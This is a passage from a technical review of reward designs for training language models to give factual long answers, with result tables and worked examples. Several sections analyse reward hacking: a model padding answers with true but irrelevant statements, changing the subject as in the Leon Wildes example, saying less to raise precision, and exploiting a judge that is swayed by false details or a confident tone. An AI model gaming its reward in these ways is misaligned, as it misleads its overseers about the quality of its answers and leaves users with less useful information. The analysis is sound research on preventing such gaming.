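The filter is far from perfect. In the trained model's answers to FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to produce errors, a randomly chosen correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about two thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing. On biographies the figure is 0.676, slightly worse than the 0.691 from the untrained model's word probabilities. A fairer baseline would have used those probabilities to filter the untrained model's claims too.

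Any threshold will therefore discard some true claims. To gauge this loss, Liu and Wang measured recall against FactRBench's lists of expected claims. Across a range of thresholds, their model had a better combination of precision and recall than the untrained one. This is the best evidence that the method does more than shorten answers. But they averaged precision over three other benchmarks, so the precision and recall figures come from different answers.

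The second method, from May, is *Only Say What You Know*. It lets a reasoning model think as usual, then scores each step with VeriScore and labels it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 edits the final answer to remove or soften anything that depends on unreliable steps. The model then trains on the labelled reasoning and the edited answer together. For the smaller Qwen models, a further stage called distillation trains them to imitate a larger model that has already learned the method.

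The researchers compared it with a continuous claim reward, which is the VeriScore for the whole answer, and with the all-or-nothing claim reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The table gives F1@K out of 100, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.60 | 65.63 | 67.49 | 61.51 |
| Refusing when unsure | 37.87 | 30.24 | 44.21 | 24.17 |
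| Continuous claim reward | 59.93 | 65.16 | 69.15 | 67.95 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 59.73 | 65.76 | 68.48 | 68.10 |
| Reliability labels and edited answers | 63.23 | 69.11 | 73.05 | 71.79 |
| The same, then distillation | 66.10 | 70.63 | – | – |

The two claim rewards score within 0.7 points of each other on every model, consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the choice between them matters little. Both raised Llama's score by more than six points but made almost no difference to the two smaller Qwen models. The new method beat the better claim reward by 3.3 to 3.9 points, even without distillation. Refusing whole questions did very poorly, because an answer with no claims scores zero.

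Only the new method trained on answers edited by GPT-5, so the comparison is uneven. To measure how much the edits contributed, the researchers trained on them without the reliability labels. This version averaged 69.74 across five benchmarks with Qwen3 14B and 67.79 with Llama, about 40% and 60% of the full method's gain. So a good part of the benefit comes from imitating answers edited by GPT-5.

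However, the model does learn to use the labels to decide what to include in its answer. When the researchers changed some labels in a trained model's reasoning from unreliable to reliable, the final answer became longer, and the reverse change made it shorter.

It is harder to tell whether the answers also became more accurate. Answers from the three Qwen models became 56% to 63% shorter, while the reasoning before them shrank by only 3% to 13%. In a sample of 1,000 training answers, GPT-5's edits had raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. Removing about 15% of the claims would achieve that if every removed claim were false. The trained models cut a far larger share of their text. Some of what they cut may have been repetition or polite padding, but they probably dropped many true claims too.

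F1@K can rise even when an answer loses supported claims. Suppose K is 20 and 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is capped at 1, and its F1@20 is 0.86. A shorter version with 20 supported claims out of 22 scores 0.95, although it drops ten supported claims along with eight unsupported ones. The higher scores in the table could therefore come from models that mostly say less. The average number of supported claims per answer, before and after training, would show how much detail the answers lost.

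Neither method teaches the model new facts, and leaving claims out helps only a limited amount when the model doesn't know the subject. On biographies, the full method in *Only Say What You Know* raised Qwen3 8B's score from 39.9 to 49.6. When given retrieved documents, the untrained model scored 84.4 and the trained model scored 88.2.

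## Combining claim checks with a judgement of the whole answer

A claim checker tests only whether each claim has support, so a model can raise its score by saying less or by adding easy facts that nobody asked for. Someone who reads the whole answer can notice both problems, but often misses a wrong date. Several researchers have concluded that the two judgements measure different things and should be combined in one reward. Wu and colleagues had already done part of this by training one of their three reward models on pairs of whole answers, though that model judged only completeness.

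### A reward with three terms

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* adds a judge's verdict to two terms based on claim counts:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W

As before, S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ, and an answer in the wrong format scores −1.

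The first term is close to factual precision and is meant to discourage false claims. Chen and colleagues point out that plain precision favours short answers, because writing one correct fact is much easier than writing 50 without an error. They added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also reduces the problem a little, because an answer with one claim scores 0.5 if it is true, while an answer with 50 claims scores 0.98 if all are true.

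The second term discourages short answers more directly. The logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before, so going from 5 supported claims to 10 adds 0.61λ, while going from 45 to 50 adds only 0.10λ.

The third term is meant to keep the answer on topic. Without it, a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article for every question and score very well. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an early experiment, when they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

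The judge is the untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. It writes its own answer as the reference, then decides whether that answer or the one being judged is better. Its instructions are to ignore length and not to verify any facts, which leaves fact-checking to the claim checker.

In the earlier example, answer B (20 of 25 claims supported) scored higher than answer A (9 of 10) once λ exceeded about 0.07. That still holds if the judge reaches the same verdict on both. With μ at 0.1, B scores higher even without a detail term if only B beats the reference. If only A beats it, B scores higher only once λ exceeds about 0.20.

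### What each term contributed

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own most precise answers, then trained it further with either DPO or a variant of GRPO. The table gives averages over six sets of fact-seeking prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
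|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | – | – | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| Offline (DPO) | – | – | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| Online, precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Online, precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Online, precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Online, all three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
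| Online, all three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Offline training raised precision by 22.8 points, but the resulting answers won only 37.8% of comparisons. The main online model raised precision by 23.1 points, made 23% more supported claims and won 54.4% of comparisons. λ is zero for that model, so it uses only two of the three terms.

The researchers credit both online training and the new reward for this result. They ranked the DPO pairs by precision alone, and online training with only the precision term won 43.5% of comparisons. Moving online therefore accounts for about a third of the gap in win rate between the two models, and adding the judge's term accounts for the rest. A DPO model trained on pairs ranked by the combined reward would have made the comparison fairer.

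When the detail term was used without a judge, precision and the number of supported claims went up, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers read the answers and found that the model was adding general statements that were true but less relevant. Claim counts cannot detect this kind of reward hacking, because every count except the number of unsupported claims improved. With the judge's term in place, a λ of 0.01 gave more detail with a small loss in win rate, while a λ of 0.1 brought the win rate back below 50%.

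The effect of the smaller weight is surprisingly large, though. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more true claim adds 0.0064 through the first term and 0.0003 through the detail term. The detail term therefore strengthens the incentive to add a true claim by about 5%. That seems unlikely to produce eight more supported claims per answer, so part of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

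Results also varied between the prompt sets, which the averages don't show. The main model won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, but only about half on the other four sets. On prompts from the hard part of FACTORY, a human-checked set, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, yet the win rate was 47.1%. The model either recalled far more than before or moved towards easier statements. Measuring the relevance of single claims would have settled which, but the researchers didn't do this. This set accounts for about 40% of the average gain in detail.

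Two other teams have tested the reward. Amatya and colleagues' short reproduction did not recover the gains. *Only Say What You Know* used a continuous claim reward that also included terms for detail and relevance. This reward helped Llama 3.1 8B but not the smaller Qwen models. That comparison used F1@K, which ignores relevance, so it doesn't show whether the judge's term improved relevance.

### How much filler a small bonus can stop

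When the judge's verdict has a weight μ of 0.1, it can change which of two answers scores higher only if their first terms are within 0.1 of each other. Suppose an answer gives one correct fact about Leon Wildes and 20 correct statements about immigration law. It scores 21/22, or 0.95, even if it loses to the reference. A biography with 6 of its 12 claims supported scores 6/13 + 0.1, or 0.56, if it beats the reference. The weight would have to be about 0.5 for the biography to score higher.

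For a famous person, the same bonus is enough. A biography with 24 supported claims out of 26 scores 24/27 + 0.1, or 0.99, which is higher than the digression's score. The judge's term can keep a model on the subject when the model can make many supported claims about it, but not when it can make few and would gain the most from changing the subject. This may be why the term helped on average in Chen and colleagues' experiment even though it can't prevent the failure they describe.

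The term also does little to encourage honesty about unfamiliar subjects. If the untrained model invents a full biography as the reference answer, a short reply admitting ignorance will probably lose to it and get no reward from the term, because the judge is instructed not to check facts.

### Key points in place of counts

A judge can also check whether an answer contains the specific points the question calls for. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this with a separate list of key points for each question. They object to measuring answers by length or number of claims, because filler inflates both, and to pairwise preferences, because these don't identify what is missing. Several of them had worked on the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, which led models to make fewer claims.

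GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a list of required and optional points, and a third model merges the two lists, keeping at most 25 points. Coverage, C, depends on the required points first:

- while any required point is missing, C = 0.8 × the share of required points covered;
- once the answer covers them all, C = 0.8 + 0.2 × the share of optional points covered.

A language model reads the answer, labels each sentence as supported or not, and marks each key point as covered or missing. G is 1 if every factual sentence is supported and 0 otherwise.

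For the question about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes, a list might require four points: physics in 1903, research on radiation, chemistry in 1911, and the discovery of polonium and radium. The short answer covers two, so C is 0.4, and the longer one covers three, so C is 0.6. If the reward is 0.5G + 0.5C, the short answer scores 0.7 and the longer one only 0.3, because the error in "medicine" makes G zero. Correcting that word would raise the longer answer's score to 0.9, with or without the sentence about Warsaw. This is an improvement on counting claims because filler doesn't raise the score.

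Wang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3 4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They tested five rewards, using GRPO and the same 4,000 prompts each time. In the table, "error-free" is the share of answers in which every factual sentence had support, and S is the number of supported sentences rather than supported claims.

| Reward | Qwen: error-free | Coverage | Factual sentences | Llama: error-free | Coverage | Factual sentences |
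|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| G | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| G + 0.1 log(1 + S) + 0.1W | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |
| C | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |

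Rewarding only error-free answers made both models say less. In early runs with the Llama model, answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. Rewarding only coverage made the models say more, and fewer of their answers were error-free than before training.

The researchers recommend the reward 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W, which keeps a small pairwise term despite their objections to pairwise preferences. Only this reward raised both models' share of error-free answers, coverage and scores on two tests unlike the training data. On CL-bench, which scores answers against its own task-specific checklists, Qwen rose from 12.6% to 13.6% and Llama from 6.4% to 9.5%. On creative writing, Qwen's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 20.8% to 29.2% and Llama's from 4.6% to 5.8%. Training on G alone lowered all four figures.

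The trade-off remains. With the recommended reward, 73% of Qwen's answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence, compared with 59% when G was the whole reward. G probably contributes to this, because once an answer contains one unsupported sentence, further errors don't lower the reward, while each additional key point still raises it. The policy also has no access to the list of key points, so making more statements improves its chances of covering one. Replacing G with factual precision would penalise every error, but none of the five rewards does this. The third row of the table is therefore not a full test of Chen and colleagues' reward, whose first term is graded.

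One benchmark distorts the Qwen results. On biographies written without a source document, the untrained model covered about 39% of the key points, while every trained version covered 4% to 5%. The rewards are unlikely to explain this drop, because even the model trained on coverage alone fell that far, and the researchers may have scored the untrained model under different conditions. On the other three benchmarks, coverage averaged 48% before training, 43% with G alone, 55% with the version adapted from Chen and colleagues and 65% with the recommended reward. Rewarding key points still gave clearly higher coverage, but a general reward for detail and relevance seems to have helped more than Wang and colleagues concluded.

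The lists also depend on the accuracy of the models that write them. Half of the training prompts had no source document, so GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote their key points from memory. If a listed point is false, the coverage term trains the model to state it. The researchers used the same method to write the lists for training and for most of their tests, so those tests would not expose such mistakes.

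### Checklists of what the model already knows

A list written by stronger models can include facts the model being trained has never learned, and rewarding it for covering them encourages guessing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, instead build the list from the model's own answers, so it contains only facts the model can already state. They sample eight answers to each question from the model before training, extract the claims, check them against Wikipedia and keep the supported ones. For Qwen2.5 14B, removing duplicates and minor facts reduces about 38 supported claims per question to a checklist of about 11.

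During training, the reward depends mainly on three scores:

- recall, the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly;
- checklist precision, the number of checklist facts stated correctly divided by the number stated correctly or contradicted;
- truthfulness, the average rating of the answer's claims by a small model trained on checked claims.

The reward also includes 0.1 times the score of an ordinary preference model and a penalty for excessive length. Training requires no searches, which makes it much faster.

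The table shows how the weights on the three scores affected Qwen2.5 14B. LongWiki's questions are based on Wikipedia articles. The win rates are against the untrained model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Weights: recall / checklist precision / truthfulness | LongWiki recall@32 | LongWiki precision | FACTORY recall@64 | FACTORY precision | FACTORY win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.239 | 0.314 | – |
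| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.243 | 0.266 | 81.5% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.296 | 0.350 | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 0.241 | 0.435 | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.243 | 0.492 | 15.3% |

Training on truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but nearly halved recall on LongWiki. Training on the checklist alone lowered precision slightly. With weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, recall and precision improved on both sets, and the model's FActScore on biographies rose from 46.8% to 61.2%.

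It is less clear that the checklist itself matters. Li and colleagues also trained a fine-tuned version of the model with a simpler reward, FActScore plus the number of claims. The full method had a higher F1@K than this version on LongWiki (0.651 versus 0.610) and LongFact (0.692 versus 0.685), but a lower one on FACTORY (0.242 versus 0.247). F1@K can't show whether the checklist taught the model to choose more important facts.

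Filler can still raise this reward because the truthfulness score is an average. If an answer has 20 claims with an average rating of 0.6, adding ten generic claims rated 0.95 lifts the average to 0.72. Truthfulness has a weight of 1/2, so the reward rises by 0.058. Stating one more fact from a checklist of 11 adds only 0.023 through recall. The length penalty discourages padding only in answers that are already long.

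### The judge's biases

A judge told to ignore facts can be swayed by false details that make an answer look complete, and telling it to consider facts may not fix this. Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to rank answers on factuality and comprehensiveness, and showed it each pair in both orders. On FACTORY, the model trained on the checklist alone and the one trained on truthfulness alone had the same recall of 0.243, or about 16 supported claims per answer. The checklist model made far more unsupported claims, with a precision of 0.266 against 0.492, yet it won 81.5% of its comparisons, while the truthfulness model won 15.3%. The answers may have differed in other ways, such as structure or relevance, but a judge that gave much weight to accuracy would be unlikely to produce such a gap.

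This also weakens the evidence for combined rewards, because the researchers measured overall quality with the same kind of judge. A model trained to score well with one language model may score well with another for the same bad reasons. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no people checked their results. However, their main model didn't win by making more claims, since it made about 40 per answer and the untrained model made about 46.

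Wang and colleagues got mixed results when they added the pairwise term to their reward. Qwen gave slightly more error-free answers and won many more creative-writing comparisons. Llama also won more of these comparisons, but its share of error-free answers fell from 49.9% to 38.2%. The figures for the separate benchmarks imply a smaller fall, to about 45%.

Keeping the judge's weight low limits the damage. Under Chen and colleagues' main reward, an answer with 20 supported claims and no false ones scores 0.95 before the judge's verdict. Adding two false claims lowers that score by 0.08, but still raises the total reward if they persuade the judge to prefer the answer. A third would bring the loss to 0.12, which is more than the judge's bonus. A confident tone adds no claims, so the policy can adopt one without lowering the score.

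Stopping the digression about immigration law would take a μ of roughly 0.5, which would let a favourable verdict outweigh as many as 23 false claims in the same answer. No weight in this formula is both high enough to stop filler about unfamiliar subjects and low enough to keep the judge from rewarding false details.

A judge could instead decide which claims address the question, so that S counts only claims that are both supported and relevant. The digression about Wildes would then score 1/22, or 0.05, and the half-correct biography 0.46. Stopping after the one known fact would score 0.5, slightly more than the biography. Amatya and colleagues recommend research into such rewards, but their own filter wrongly removed many relevant claims, so it isn't accurate enough to use in one.
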